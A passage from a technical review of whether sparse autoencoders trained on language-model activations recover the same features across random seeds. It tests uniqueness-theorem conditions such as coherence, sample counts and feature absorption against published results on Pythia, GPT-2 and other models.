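Their proof relies on a wide network for a good start, because a single random atom seldom points clearly towards one feature. With enough random atoms, some will be closer than usual to each feature, but the closest atom improves very slowly with width. In 768 dimensions, even the closest of $10^{15}$ random atoms would have a cosine of only about 0.3 with a given feature. At realistic widths, a good start can therefore mean only that some atoms are slightly closer to a feature than the rest, and training would have to amplify that difference.

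The theorem's reliance on width also limits what it implies about different seeds. Runs can recover the features well and still differ in their spare atoms, as in Song and colleagues' experiment with 160 atoms and 80 features. To compare such runs fairly, we would need to know which atoms are spare, and nobody knows this for real activations.

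## Do language-model activations meet the conditions?

The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M are a good test case because the published results include the reconstruction error and a measure of how much the atoms overlap. The layer-12 activations have d = 768 entries. Each SAE has m = 4,096 atoms and k = 40, and trained on 512 million tokens without repeats. The uniqueness theorems are about a true dictionary, which nobody can inspect. Suppose for now that one exists with the same m and k. The values of d, m and k then determine whether some of the conditions hold, and the trained SAEs give indirect evidence about others.

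### Spark and coherence

Two codes with 40 atoms each involve at most 80 different atoms, and almost any 80 vectors in 768 dimensions are linearly independent. A generic dictionary of this size has spark 769, so its codes are unique for k up to 384. A k of 40 is therefore well within the limit set by the spark condition, unless the model's features are arranged so that some set of 80 or fewer is linearly dependent.

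Language-model activations might meet the conditions. If a model stored the seven days of the week as seven directions in one plane, any three of them would be dependent and the spark would be 3. The weaker condition of Garfinkle and Hillar, which considers only pairs of supports that occur in the data, could still hold. As long as no token activates two days at once, two supports contain at most two of the days between them, and two different directions in a plane are independent.

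The coherence test can't succeed for any dictionary of this size. By the lower bound on coherence given earlier, known as the Welch bound,

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{4096-768}{768\times 4095}} \approx 0.0325, \qquad \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{0.0325}\right)\approx 15.9$$

so even the best possible dictionary proves uniqueness only for k up to 15. For k = 40 the coherence would have to be below 1/79, or 0.0127. The same bound shows that at most 875 atoms could be that far apart in 768 dimensions, and that 4,096 atoms would need at least 2,474 dimensions. A random dictionary does much worse than the best one. The closest of its 8.4 million pairs of atoms typically has a cosine of about 0.19, which is enough only for k = 3.

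Failing this test tells us little about whether SAEs trained from different seeds will agree, though. The random features in Nelson and colleagues' synthetic data, with the same d, m and k, fail it just as badly, but the SAEs with the five-step encoder (iSAE-ME) learned nearly identical dictionaries from every seed.

### How many samples are enough?

Garfinkle and Hillar's general bound, which uses supports arranged in a ring, is

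$$N = m(k-1)\binom{m}{k}+m$$

There are about 3.2 × 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 atoms from 4,096, so the required number of samples is N ≈ 4,096 × 39 × 3.2 × 10⁹⁶ ≈ 5 × 10¹⁰¹. The SAEs were trained on about 5 × 10⁸ tokens, which is too few by a factor of about 10⁹³.

That number is so large mostly because the rival dictionary can spread the samples over all 3.2 × 10⁹⁶ supports. The number of true supports matters much less. As few as 512 can be enough if each atom appears in a different combination of five supports, but this only lowers the bound to 6 × 10¹⁰⁰. If the rival also used at most 512 supports, each true support would need only 39 × 512 + 1 = 19,969 samples, for a total of about 10 million, a fiftieth of the Pythia data.

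Garfinkle and Hillar note that the argument can also succeed by luck with fewer samples, which they compare to the birthday paradox. This is unrealistic here if supports are random, because it would take on the order of 10⁴⁸ samples before two were likely to share a support.

We can also estimate the minimum number of samples by counting equations and unknowns. Each noiseless sample adds 768 equations and 40 unknown weights, for a net gain of 728 equations. The dictionary has 4,096 × 767 unknowns once the atoms have fixed lengths. With fewer than 4,096 × 767/728 ≈ 4,316 samples, there are more unknowns than equations, and typical data fit a continuous family of dictionaries. The number of samples required for uniqueness is therefore between 4,316 and 5 × 10¹⁰¹.

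Nelson and colleagues' synthetic experiment suggests that the number of samples needed is much closer to the lower end. They trained on 40,000 batches of 2,048 samples, or about 82 million samples, and almost certainly no two had the same support. The iSAE-ME runs still agreed almost perfectly, so separate runs can learn the same dictionary from random data with far fewer samples than the theorem requires, and without the repeated supports that its proof relies on. The Pythia SAEs were trained on six times as many samples.

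Text is less favourable than random data because some features are rare. A feature that appears once in ten million tokens would appear only about 51 times in the whole training run. The total number of tokens doesn't look like the main obstacle, but it may be too small for the atoms that represent rare features.

### Do 40 atoms reproduce an activation?

The theorems require an exact or nearly exact fit. The table compares the errors on Pythia with those on synthetic data and on DINOv2, a vision model whose activations also have 768 entries. The average deviation is the measure of approximate RIP described earlier. It is zero when atoms used together are perpendicular.

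| Data | Squared error, TopK | Average deviation, TopK | Squared error, iSAE-ME | Average deviation, iSAE-ME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, random features | 0.447 | 0.098 | 0.001 | 0.102 |
| Synthetic, mixture | 0.357 | 0.120 | 0.040 | 0.230 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.148 | 0.132 |
| DINOv2 | 0.217 | 0.163 | 0.191 | 0.137 |

Since the activations have length one, a squared error of 0.166 corresponds to a residual of length 0.41. Even if any 80 atoms were perpendicular to each other and the codes were as varied as codes of length one can be, the formula in Nelson and colleagues' theorem would limit the residual's length to 0.0066. The actual residual is about 60 times as long, so Pythia violates this condition whatever its features are.

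A large error doesn't show that the activations lack sparse linear structure. The TopK SAE fitted Pythia better than it fitted the synthetic data, which are exact 40-sparse combinations by construction. Most of its error on the synthetic data arose because it couldn't use negative weights and had only one encoding step.

The improvement from a better SAE is more informative. Changing from TopK to iSAE-ME reduced the error by more than 99 percent on random features and by 89 percent on the mixture, but by only 11 percent on Pythia. If Pythia's activations were also exact 40-sparse combinations of 4,096 features, and training worked as well on them, the error should have almost disappeared. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation is the main problem on real activations, though they allow that their SAEs may be too small. The true m or k may be larger, or there may be no exact sparse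 code at any size. We can't tell from the errors alone which explanation is right.

The results of Gerasimov and colleagues on GPT-2 show no obvious true value of k either. The variance their TopK SAEs left unexplained fell gradually from 13.8 percent at k = 32 to 9.8 percent at k = 80. With an ideal encoder and enough atoms, the unexplained variance should drop to zero once k reaches the true number of active features. A one-step encoder would blur such a drop, so its absence is weak evidence against a true k.

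Several recovery theorems also require positive and negative weights to balance, as they do in the synthetic data. Allowing negative weights reduced the error on the synthetic data but increased it slightly on Pythia, from 0.166 to 0.177. This suggests that most features in Pythia have weights of one sign, which would break the assumption of random signs. But Nelson and colleagues note that earlier work found lower errors with negative weights, and the difference may come from the training procedure.

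### What is in the residual?

The sparse model could still be right if the residual were independent noise, and the theorems with noise would then apply. But some of the residual is information that Pythia uses to predict the next token. When reconstructions replaced Pythia's activations, its cross-entropy loss (lower is better) was 3.974 with the TopK SAE and 3.906 with iSAE-ME, so iSAE-ME recovered some of the useful information that the TopK SAE had left out.

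*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examines such residuals, mainly in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. A linear function of the activation predicts a large fraction of the error vector, and another predicts the error's length accurately. The length of a small SAE's error on a token also predicts the length of a large SAE's error on the same token.

Noise could explain the first finding. If noise varies in directions the features hardly use, an SAE would leave those components out of its reconstruction, and they are a linear function of the activation. The findings about length are harder to explain this way. In hundreds of dimensions, the length of independent noise of constant strength varies by only a few percent, leaving little to predict. Either the noise is stronger on some tokens than on others, or the SAEs consistently miss something in those tokens.

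The study divides the unexplained variance into features absent from the dictionary, a linear error and a nonlinear error, and attributes part of the nonlinear error to the encoder. Each part would affect uniqueness differently. Absent features mean only that m is too small. A linear error could come from a component present on nearly every token, which a sparse code represents badly. A nonlinear error that persisted with an ideal encoder would be evidence against the linear model. But the breakdown for very large SAEs assumes that trends in smaller ones continue, and there is no similar breakdown for the Pythia SAEs.

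Nelson and colleagues picture the activations as lying on a curved surface that an SAE approximates with flat patches, in which case there may be no true dictionary to recover. For example, suppose the activations are spread evenly around a circle, and the SAE has eight evenly spaced atoms and k = 1. The mean squared error is 0.05, and rotating all eight atoms by the same angle doesn't change it. The atoms from two runs could differ by up to half the spacing, where the cosine between matched atoms is 0.92. So curvature can make the dictionary ambiguous even with unlimited, noiseless data, although the runs in this example would still look fairly similar.

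### How much do atoms that occur together overlap?

The average deviation of the TopK SAE on Pythia is 0.183, compared with about 0.10 for random directions. Nelson and colleagues compute it from the 80 atoms with the largest encoder outputs for a token, before TopK discards any, to find sets of atoms that are likely to interfere. The corresponding typical cosine between two atoms is 0.048 on Pythia and 0.036 for random directions, which seems like a small difference.

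But the average deviation can be small even when the weights of some atoms are impossible to tell apart. If two of the 80 atoms are identical, for example, they add only 2/80 = 0.025 to the average. Three identical pairs among otherwise random atoms would give about 0.18, almost exactly the value on Pythia.

The overlaps could instead all be slightly larger than random, which would be more favourable. Directions spread evenly over 432 dimensions instead of 768 would also have an average deviation of 0.183, and the eigenvalues of their matrix of inner products would run from about 0.32 to 2.05. No combination of 80 atoms would come close to zero, so 40-sparse codes would be unique. However, the constant δ would still be about 1.05, just above the theorem's limit of 1. The theorem also requires the limit to hold for every pair of supports that occurs, while 0.183 is an average over tokens.

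Anyone with the trained SAE could check this by computing the smallest and largest eigenvalues for each set instead of the average. This would show whether the learned dictionary meets the condition, but not whether the true one does.

### Do the codes vary enough?

The theorem also requires that, for every support, the 40 weights fill a region of positive volume. Nelson and colleagues consider failures of this condition pathological. For a fixed support, the encoder is linear apart from an offset, so if the activations vary in 40 independent ways, the weights do too, unless the encoder discards some of that variation.

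But the activations may not vary that much. A TopK SAE uses 40 atoms for every token, even a simple one. If the tokens with a given support vary in only ten independent ways, their weights lie in a ten-dimensional slice, which has zero volume in the 40-dimensional space. Strictly, the condition fails for every language model, because a limited context allows only finitely many texts and each text gives one activation. There are so many possible texts that a continuous distribution may be a good approximation, but testing this would require many tokens with exactly the same support.

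Another assumption is that the weights are the least-squares fit for the chosen atoms. A one-step encoder doesn't ensure this. It's the easiest violation to repair, since one can keep the 40 atoms the SAE chose and refit their weights after training, if negative weights are acceptable.

### Features that appear only with another feature

The theorems also need varied supports, and here failure does more than remove a guarantee. Suppose a child feature with direction $a_c$ appears only when a parent feature with direction $a_p$ is also present. For any number t,

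$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p - t z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c + t a_p)$$

Another dictionary can therefore replace the child's direction with $a_c + t a_p$ and adjust the parent's weight to compensate. The parent was already active wherever the child was, so no code needs an extra atom, and the codes for samples without the child don't change. Since $t$ can take any value, infinitely many dictionaries fit the data equally well with the same k.

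Let the parent be "starts with S", at (1, 0), and the child be the word "short", at (0, 1), so that the token "short" has the activation (1, 1). The table shows three dictionaries that reproduce it exactly:

| t | Child's atom, scaled to length one | Weight on parent | Weight on child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 1.41 |
| −1 | (−0.71, 0.71) | 2 | 1.41 |

All the weights are nonnegative, so requiring nonnegative weights doesn't remove the ambiguity. The child's atoms for t = 1 and t = −1 are perpendicular, so an experimenter comparing these two dictionaries would conclude that the child's atom in one had no counterpart in the other.

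The singleton intersection property excludes this case, because every support that contains the child also contains the parent. Garfinkle and Hillar prove only that their conditions are sufficient, and leave open which are necessary. The derivation above shows that the singleton intersection property is necessary, because the dictionary isn't unique if any feature always appears with another. The ambiguity affects the child's atom, but not necessarily the rest of the dictionary.

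A feature that is active on every token would be a parent to all the others, and every atom could absorb some of it. The SAE's learned offset removes such a feature only if the feature's weight is the same on every token. Scaling activations to length one can make that weight vary. If the original activation is b + Dz, dividing it by its length gives b a weight that varies across tokens.

Training favours t = 1. The parent then drops out of the code for "short", so a TopK SAE can use the free place for another atom. An L1 penalty also favours t = 1, because the sum of the weights falls from 2 to 1.41. The result is feature absorption. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, illustrates it with this same pair of features, following work by Chanin and colleagues. To detect absorption, researchers train a linear probe, a simple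 classifier, to recognise words that start with S. They then look for tokens where the probe responds strongly and the SAE's general atom doesn't, while another active atom points partly in the probe's direction. In the example, the absorbed atom has a cosine of 0.71 with the parent. The test would miss a negative t, because the parent then stays active, with an inflated weight.

A few exceptions wouldn't fix the child's direction in practice. Suppose "short" appeared without its parent in 1 percent of cases. The absorbed atom would reproduce (0, 1) with a squared error of 0.5, which averages to 0.005 over all tokens with the child. If the child occurs once in a thousand tokens, the overall loss rises by 0.000005, compared with a total of 0.166 on Pythia. In return, the SAE uses one fewer atom in the other 99 percent of cases.

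Absorption does not necessarily make runs disagree. If every run absorbs the parent completely, they all learn the same wrong atom. Disagreement is more likely when the ratio of the two weights varies between tokens, because no single t then removes the parent everywhere. Measuring t across seeds would show which of these happens.

Alternatively, the model might store "short" as a single direction, (1, 1), and never use the other two separately. The absorbed dictionary would then be the true one. We can't tell from the activations which description is right, because both fit them equally well.

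### Is high coherence unavoidable?

Barez and colleagues write that high coherence is "likely unavoidable" in language models because of the models' complicated structure and the correlations between features. This is certainly true here if high coherence means anything above the limit for the classical test, since no dictionary of 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions has a coherence below 0.0325. If it means that the model's own features lie close together, the claim needs evidence about those features.

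As evidence, Barez and colleagues cite *The geometry of concepts*, by Li and colleagues, which studies the structure of SAE features (atoms in the terms used here). Atoms can be close for reasons unrelated to the model. Absorption gives a child's atom a cosine of 0.71 with its parent even if the true directions are perpendicular. Barez and colleagues themselves describe SAEs that learn several copies of one feature, and list poor local minima and too little pressure towards sparsity among the causes. A single such copy raises the coherence to nearly 1.

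Training can also make features look further apart than they are. On the synthetic mixture, the TopK SAE's average deviation was about half that of the iSAE-ME SAE, which probably recovered the features much better.

On Pythia, adding a penalty on overlap to an SAE that allows negative weights reduced the average deviation from 0.183 to 0.114, while the squared error rose only from 0.177 to 0.179. Two dictionaries can therefore fit the data almost equally well but differ considerably in how close their features are, so low coherence in a learned dictionary is no better evidence about the underlying features than high coherence.

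It is still plausible that related features share part of their direction, and Barez and colleagues may be right about the model. Directions found without an SAE, such as those of linear probes for known concepts, would be more independent evidence. But probes have biases too, since a probe for one concept can pick up another that often occurs with it.

High coherence would not prove that the dictionary is ambiguous, because low coherence is only a sufficient condition. Most of the other conditions are also only sufficient, so violating them just removes a theorem's guarantee. In the table, only the minimum number of samples and the requirement that no feature always accompany another are necessary.

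| Condition | Pythia-160M, with m = 4,096 and k = 40 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spark above 80 | Untestable, but generic dictionaries meet it | The true features are unknown |
| Coherence below 1/79 | Violated | The lowest possible value is 0.0325 |
| Sufficient number of samples | Violated | 5 × 10¹⁰¹ samples against 5 × 10⁸ tokens |
| Minimum number of samples | Met | 4,316 samples |
| Bounded activations | Met | All have length one |
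| Nearly exact fit | Violated | Residual of 0.41, with a limit of at most 0.0066 |
| Exactly 40 active features per token | Untestable | No SAE fits well enough to count them |
| Balanced positive and negative weights | Probably violated | Allowing negative weights didn't reduce the error |
| Approximate RIP with δ below 1 | Untestable for the true dictionary | Only an average for learned atoms is available |
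| Weights that fill a region for each support | Untestable in practice | Too few tokens share a support |
| Least-squares weights | Violated, but repairable | The encoder doesn't refit them |
| No feature always accompanies another | Probably violated | Specific features imply general ones |

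## Which features change between runs, and why?

Pythia's activations violate several conditions of the uniqueness theorems, but we can't predict from this which atoms will differ between two runs. Researchers have proposed causes that allow more specific predictions. The SAE may have the wrong number of atoms, some features may be too rare to learn reliably, or groups of features may share so few dimensions that many sets of atoms fit them equally well.

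### Too many atoms or too few

An SAE with more atoms than features can recover every feature and still differ from another run. This happened in the earlier experiment of Song and colleagues with 80 features and 160 atoms, where the mean cosine similarity was 0.95 with the features but only 0.77 between runs. They call the cause of this difference "selection ambiguity".

Suppose there are three perpendicular features and four atoms. Run A learns all three features and a second copy of the first. Run B learns all three and a second copy of the second. Both runs have recovered every feature exactly. But one-to-one matching has to pair A's extra copy with B's extra copy, and their cosine is zero, so the mean matched cosine similarity is 0.75.

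The synthetic scores roughly fit this explanation. If two atoms each have a cosine of 0.95 with the same feature and their errors point in unrelated directions, their cosine with each other is about 0.90. If 80 of the 160 pairs are like this, the other 80 must average about 0.64 for the overall mean to be 0.77. Song and colleagues used 20-dimensional activations in their related experiments, where two random dictionaries of this size would score a little under 0.6. So the spare atoms agree hardly more than random ones would.

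Both scores fell when the SAEs had too few atoms. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 80 atoms on data from 800 features, and the mean cosine was 0.75 between atoms and features and 0.60 between runs. The SAEs were only slightly better than chance at both recovery and agreement. In 20 dimensions, a random atom has a cosine of about 0.67 with the closest of 800 random directions, and two random dictionaries of 80 atoms would score about 0.5.

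It is also unclear how much of this failure comes from the shortage of atoms. The data had ten times as many features as in the other experiment, apparently in the same 20 dimensions, which makes the features harder to tell apart with any number of atoms. Training 40 atoms on the original 80 features would be a cleaner test.

Agreement between runs can also change when recovery of the true features does not. Song and colleagues divided the 800 features into groups and drew each sample's eight active features from a single group. Increasing the number of groups from one to 100 raised the agreement between runs from 0.62 to 0.67, while the cosine similarity with the true features stayed near 0.74.

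Nobody knows the right width for real activations, but we can still check predictions of the selection-ambiguity explanation. If the spare atoms are copies, nearest-neighbour matching should find many more matches than one-to-one matching, because several copies can share a neighbour. In the three-feature example, nearest-neighbour matching would match every atom. But on real SAEs the two rules give almost the same result, so exact copies can't be a common cause of disagreement.

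The number of stable atoms should also level off once the SAE has more atoms than there are features to find. Gerasimov and colleagues report the share of atoms that reappear in at least 95 percent of runs at three widths. Multiplying by the width gives these approximate numbers:

| Model and layer | 16,384 atoms | 32,768 atoms | 65,536 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 5,600 | 11,700 | 25,400 |
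| GPT-2, layer 7 | 7,300 | 14,400 | 28,300 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 8,400 | 18,600 | 20,700 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 7,600 | 17,300 | 29,900 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 9,200 | 18,000 | 31,600 |

The number of stable atoms levels off only at layer 7 of Pythia, where the last doubling of width added just 11 percent, and dead or undertrained atoms could produce the same pattern. In the other eight layers that Gerasimov and colleagues tested, the last doubling added between 62 and 127 percent. Excess width is therefore a poor explanation for the disagreement at most of these layers. This growth doesn't prove that the models have tens of thousands of separate features, because a wider SAE can also split general atoms into specific ones, and different runs may split them in the same way.

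### Rare features

Rare features could be unstable for two reasons: the SAE sees fewer examples of them, and it gains less from spending an atom on them. Song and colleagues studied the second effect with ten groups of 80 features and an SAE with 80 atoms. They made the groups unequally common according to Zipf's law, so that the group of rank i appears in proportion to 1/i. The number of atoms that the SAE devoted to a group grew faster than the group's probability p, roughly as

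$$p^{1.34}$$

The most common group appears ten times as often as the rarest, but by this formula it gets about 22 times as many atoms (36 compared with fewer than two). The common groups were also recovered better.

Song and colleagues argue that one SAE can have too many atoms for its common features and too few for its rare ones. This is plausible, but the experiment with ten groups doesn't show it, because every group had too few atoms. Even with their most unequal probabilities, the fitted formula gives the most common group only about 61 atoms for its 80 features.

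A larger model, with 400,000 features in 50,000 groups, covered a wider range of feature frequencies. With 1,000 atoms or more, pairs of atoms that were active more often matched better between runs. With 80 or 160 atoms, the relationship was weak. Training used only 100,000 samples, so the rarest features would hardly have appeared, and the experiment can't separate the effect of too few examples from that of too few atoms.

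The same relationship appears on Pythia-160M. Song and colleagues matched the atoms of two TopK SAEs and grouped the pairs by how often they were active. The last column, calculated from their numbers, gives each group's share of the total shortfall, which is the sum of 1 minus the cosine over all pairs.

| Activations per million tokens | Pairs | Mean cosine | Standard deviation | Share of shortfall |
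|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 | 0.280 | 2% |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.742 | 0.295 | 24% |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 | 0.209 | 59% |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 | 0.157 | 14% |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 | 0.087 | Under 0.1% |

The cosine rises steadily with frequency, but few atoms are very rare or very common, so most of the shortfall from 1 comes from atoms of ordinary frequency. If every pair below 1,200 activations per million matched as well as the pairs in the next group, the mean cosine would rise from 0.83 to 0.89, which would remove only a third of the shortfall. Cosines also vary widely within each frequency group. The group explains about 6 percent of their variance, so frequency is a poor predictor of whether a particular atom will reappear.

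Even that third may be too high, because how frequency is measured could create part of the trend. Song and colleagues plot each pair at the lower of its two atoms' frequencies. Unrelated atoms often have very different frequencies, so a poorly matched pair tends to land in a lower-frequency group than its atoms would on average. If the table uses the same rule, some of the low cosines among rare atoms are there because of this sorting.

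A shortage of examples probably does not explain the unstable atoms on GPT-2 either. Gerasimov and colleagues found that these atoms were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable atoms. At the lower rate, an atom would get 1.8 million examples in a training run of one billion tokens. A few frequent atoms may raise this average, but the conclusion fits the earlier finding that about 8 percent of atoms stayed unstable even with ten times as much training.

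### Many bases for the same plane

The third explanation starts from features that share a small number of dimensions. Suppose that some features all lie in one plane and that their combinations fill it. An SAE with nonnegative weights can reproduce every point of the plane with just three atoms, 120 degrees apart, using at most two at a time. One choice is

$$(1,\,0),\quad (-0.5,\,0.87),\quad (-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

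and another, turned by 60 degrees, is

$$(0.5,\,0.87),\quad (-1,\,0),\quad (0.5,\,-0.87)$$

The point (1.5, 0.87) can be written as twice the first atom plus the second in the first set, or as twice the first atom plus the third in the other set. Both reconstructions are exact, up to rounding, and both use two atoms with weights that sum to 3, so the two sets do equally well on this point under a TopK limit or an L1 penalty. If the data fill the plane evenly, they also do equally well overall. Yet each atom is 60 degrees from the nearest atom in the other set, a cosine of 0.5. An experimenter who used a threshold of 0.7 would conclude that the two runs had nothing in common, although they found the same plane.

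Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on synthetic data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each sample was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly in every run, but the atoms for the other 20 reappeared in only about 25 percent of runs.

The result confirms that features in a shared plane are hard to recover, but rotation within the plane can't explain a figure as low as 25 percent. If 20 atoms were spread around a plane, neighbours would be 18 degrees apart on average. Nearly every atom would then have a match in any other run, because a match needs a cosine of only 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 45.6 degrees. Many of the 20 atoms must therefore point out of the plane. This is probably because a few atoms are enough to cover the plane, and the spare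 atoms may be dead or mix in other features. If so, the SAE is wider than this group of features requires, and the runs disagree partly because of the selection ambiguity that Song and colleagues describe.

The data in this experiment did contain information about the individual features. Gerasimov and colleagues took samples in which the SAE used exactly one unstable atom and subtracted the other atoms' contributions to the reconstruction. Each remainder should be close to a single feature of the plane. Clustering the remainders into 20 groups gave directions much closer to the true features than the SAE's own atoms, although the method requires knowing in advance how many features the plane contains. So the SAEs' disagreement comes at least partly from their loss rather than from ambiguity in the data.

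### Do unstable atoms share a subspace in real models?

To look for such groups on GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues measured how many dimensions the unstable atoms fill. They used the effective rank, which is computed from the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the matrix whose columns are these atoms:

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

If n singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is n. In equally large samples of atoms, the unstable atoms had an effective rank between 59 and 65 percent of d, and the stable atoms had one of about 80 percent. With d = 768, that is roughly 450 to 500 dimensions for unstable atoms and 620 for stable ones.

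The main directions of one run's unstable atoms accounted for the unstable atoms of another run almost as well as for those of the first, which suggests that different runs use similar dimensions. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable atoms in one run worked nearly as well on the others. Its F1 score, which balances missed atoms against false alarms, was about 0.7, compared with less than 0.2 for labelling every atom unstable.

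The unstable atoms of different runs therefore come from the same region of the space. That region has 450 dimensions, far more than a plane, and could consist of hundreds of small groups of features, each with its own ambiguity, or be a single broad region with no such groups. The effective rank would be similar in both cases.

The region could also be the same in each run for a simpler reason. If each run's unstable atoms were random but tended toward the directions in which activations vary most, their main directions would also carry over to other runs. Comparing the unstable atoms with randomly chosen activations, instead of evenly spread random directions, would test this. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that their results show a possible mechanism and don't prove that it causes every unstable atom.

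They suggest that attention may be one source of the low-dimensional structure. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found that the output attention adds to the residual stream has an effective rank of only about 60 percent of d, compared with about 90 percent for the residual stream itself and for feedforward outputs. The 60 percent resembles the figure for unstable atoms, but it describes activations rather than atoms, and neither paper tests whether attention outputs and unstable atoms occupy the same region.

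Their main result suggests another way low rank could lead to disagreement. In SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B, activations with a lower effective rank left more atoms dead. They attribute this to random starting atoms fitting poorly with activations that fill only part of the space. Starting the atoms inside that part and using a different optimiser reduced the share of dead atoms from 87 percent to below 1 percent in an SAE with a million atoms. Dead atoms differ between seeds even when there is no choice between equally good bases. Dead atoms are less likely to explain the results on GPT-2, because Gerasimov and colleagues trained on the residual stream and used an extra loss to revive them.

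### One dominant direction

The clearest evidence from real activations concerns a single direction, the first principal component. Language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector on a few tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that these can place between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance in a middle layer along that direction.

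A single atom could represent this component, but so could a pair. If the component is (12, 0) for some token, the atom (1, 0) with weight 12 reproduces it. The atoms (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) with weight 10 each also reproduce it, because their second coordinates cancel, and infinitely many other pairs work too. If a TopK SAE has room for both atoms, its loss is the same whether it uses the pair or the single atom. An L1 penalty would be lower for the single atom, because the weights sum to 12 instead of 20.

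Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on ten models and found 38 to 106 atoms in each that were partly aligned with the dominant direction. At most 2.6 percent of these atoms had a match in another run. To test whether the dominant component was the cause, they removed it from the activations, trained new SAEs on the remainder, and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the 50 most important atoms with a match in another run rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent.

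This is stronger evidence than the subspace measurements, because Delisle and Tan changed the supposed cause and the disagreement disappeared. But it concerns only about 1 percent of the atoms. Across the whole dictionary, still only 44 to 68 percent of the atoms matched after the change.

### Curved concepts

Some concepts vary continuously, and the model may store them along a curve or surface instead of as separate directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports such shapes for days of the week, years, colours and temperatures at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Moving an activation along the path from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's output smoothly, which suggests the model uses the shape.

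Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways an SAE can represent a curve. In capture, a small, fixed group of atoms spans the whole space that contains the curve. In shattering, each atom covers its own stretch of the curve. In dilution, which lies between these, many overlapping atoms take part and no small group is enough. When they looked for the smallest group of atoms that could reconstruct each shape on Llama, the reconstructions kept improving well beyond the number of atoms that capture would need, so they concluded that the SAEs had diluted the shapes.

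Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains why seeds disagree, since many different sets of atoms can represent the same curve. Their experiments varied the type, width and sparsity of the SAE, not the seed, so they don't test this directly. The explanation works better when a small group of atoms captures the curve, because two runs can then choose completely different bases, as in the example with three atoms in a plane. If many atoms each cover a short stretch, as in the earlier example of eight atoms around a circle, every atom will still have a close neighbour in the other run. Even four evenly spaced atoms guarantee a cosine above 0.7. Shattering would therefore lower the mean cosine slightly but wouldn't produce atoms that almost never reappear.

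Comparing groups of atoms across seeds would be a better test, but the groups are hard to find from the atoms' directions alone. Bhalla and colleagues recovered the groups for colours, days and temperature much more reliably by looking at which atoms tend to be active together or exclude each other. One could form groups this way in each run and then compare the subspaces they span.

### What do unstable atoms respond to?

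The unstable atoms on GPT-2 mostly respond to spelling, not to concepts like days or colours. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe each atom from the text that activates it. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 percent of the descriptions of unstable atoms and 11.3 percent of those of stable atoms, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1 percent of the unstable descriptions and 32.0 percent of the stable ones. Typical unstable atoms responded to words that start with "Tro" or contain "wr", while typical stable ones responded to "no longer" or to reflexive pronouns. Given only the descriptions of 100 atoms, GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart with 88 percent accuracy.

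The contrast is sharpest for atoms that almost never reappear. Their descriptions contain the word "phrase" only a fifth as often as those of atoms that reappear in 5 to 10 percent of runs, where the share is 20.5 percent.

Spelling features fit the theory fairly well. A word that starts with "Tro" also starts with "Tr" and "T", so the data can't determine the direction of the more specific features, as in the earlier example of absorption. This would also explain why unstable atoms are somewhat rarer, since specific fragments are rarer than general ones. But this is only a plausible reading of the descriptions. No experiment here tests whether unstable atoms from different runs are different combinations of the same spelling features.

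### How much do unstable atoms matter?

Unstable atoms contribute little to reconstruction on average. Gerasimov and colleagues set groups of atoms to zero and measured the effect on the reconstruction and on GPT-2's next-token prediction. Because unstable atoms are active less often, they removed four for every stable one. Based on average frequencies, the removed unstable atoms were active about 1.6 times as often in total as the removed stable ones, but removing them did much less damage on both measures.

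Unstable atoms also make up only about 3 of the 64 active on a typical token, based on the shares and average frequencies. About 38 are stable, and the rest are in between.

Delisle and Tan ranked atoms by importance, measured by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each atom on its own. Over all atoms, more important ones were slightly more likely to reappear in another run, as Gerasimov and colleagues would predict. The trend reversed only at the top of the ranking. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important atoms had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 atoms chosen at random.

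The top atoms also appear more important than they are. Removing one atom from the pair that represents (12, 0) leaves (6, −8), which has a large component in a direction where the activation had none. Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top atom that lies outside the dominant direction, and this caused 88 to 100 percent of the damage in the four models they tested. So most of the damage comes from disrupting a cancellation between atoms, and is little evidence of what the removed atom represents.

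Gerasimov and colleagues also studied the middle of GPT-2, so it is less clear why they didn't see this effect. If their SAEs had about 65 such atoms among some 1,600 unstable ones, removing 400 unstable atoms at random would have removed about 16 of the 65. They rescaled the activations before training, which may be why they didn't see the effect. Delisle and Tan found that normalisation weakens the effect of massive activations in some published SAEs.

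An atom's match in another run may not be able to replace it. Li (2026) tested this on two vision models in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. Li removed an atom, separately removed its match, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the change from removing the original atom. Between 12 and 70 percent of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width.

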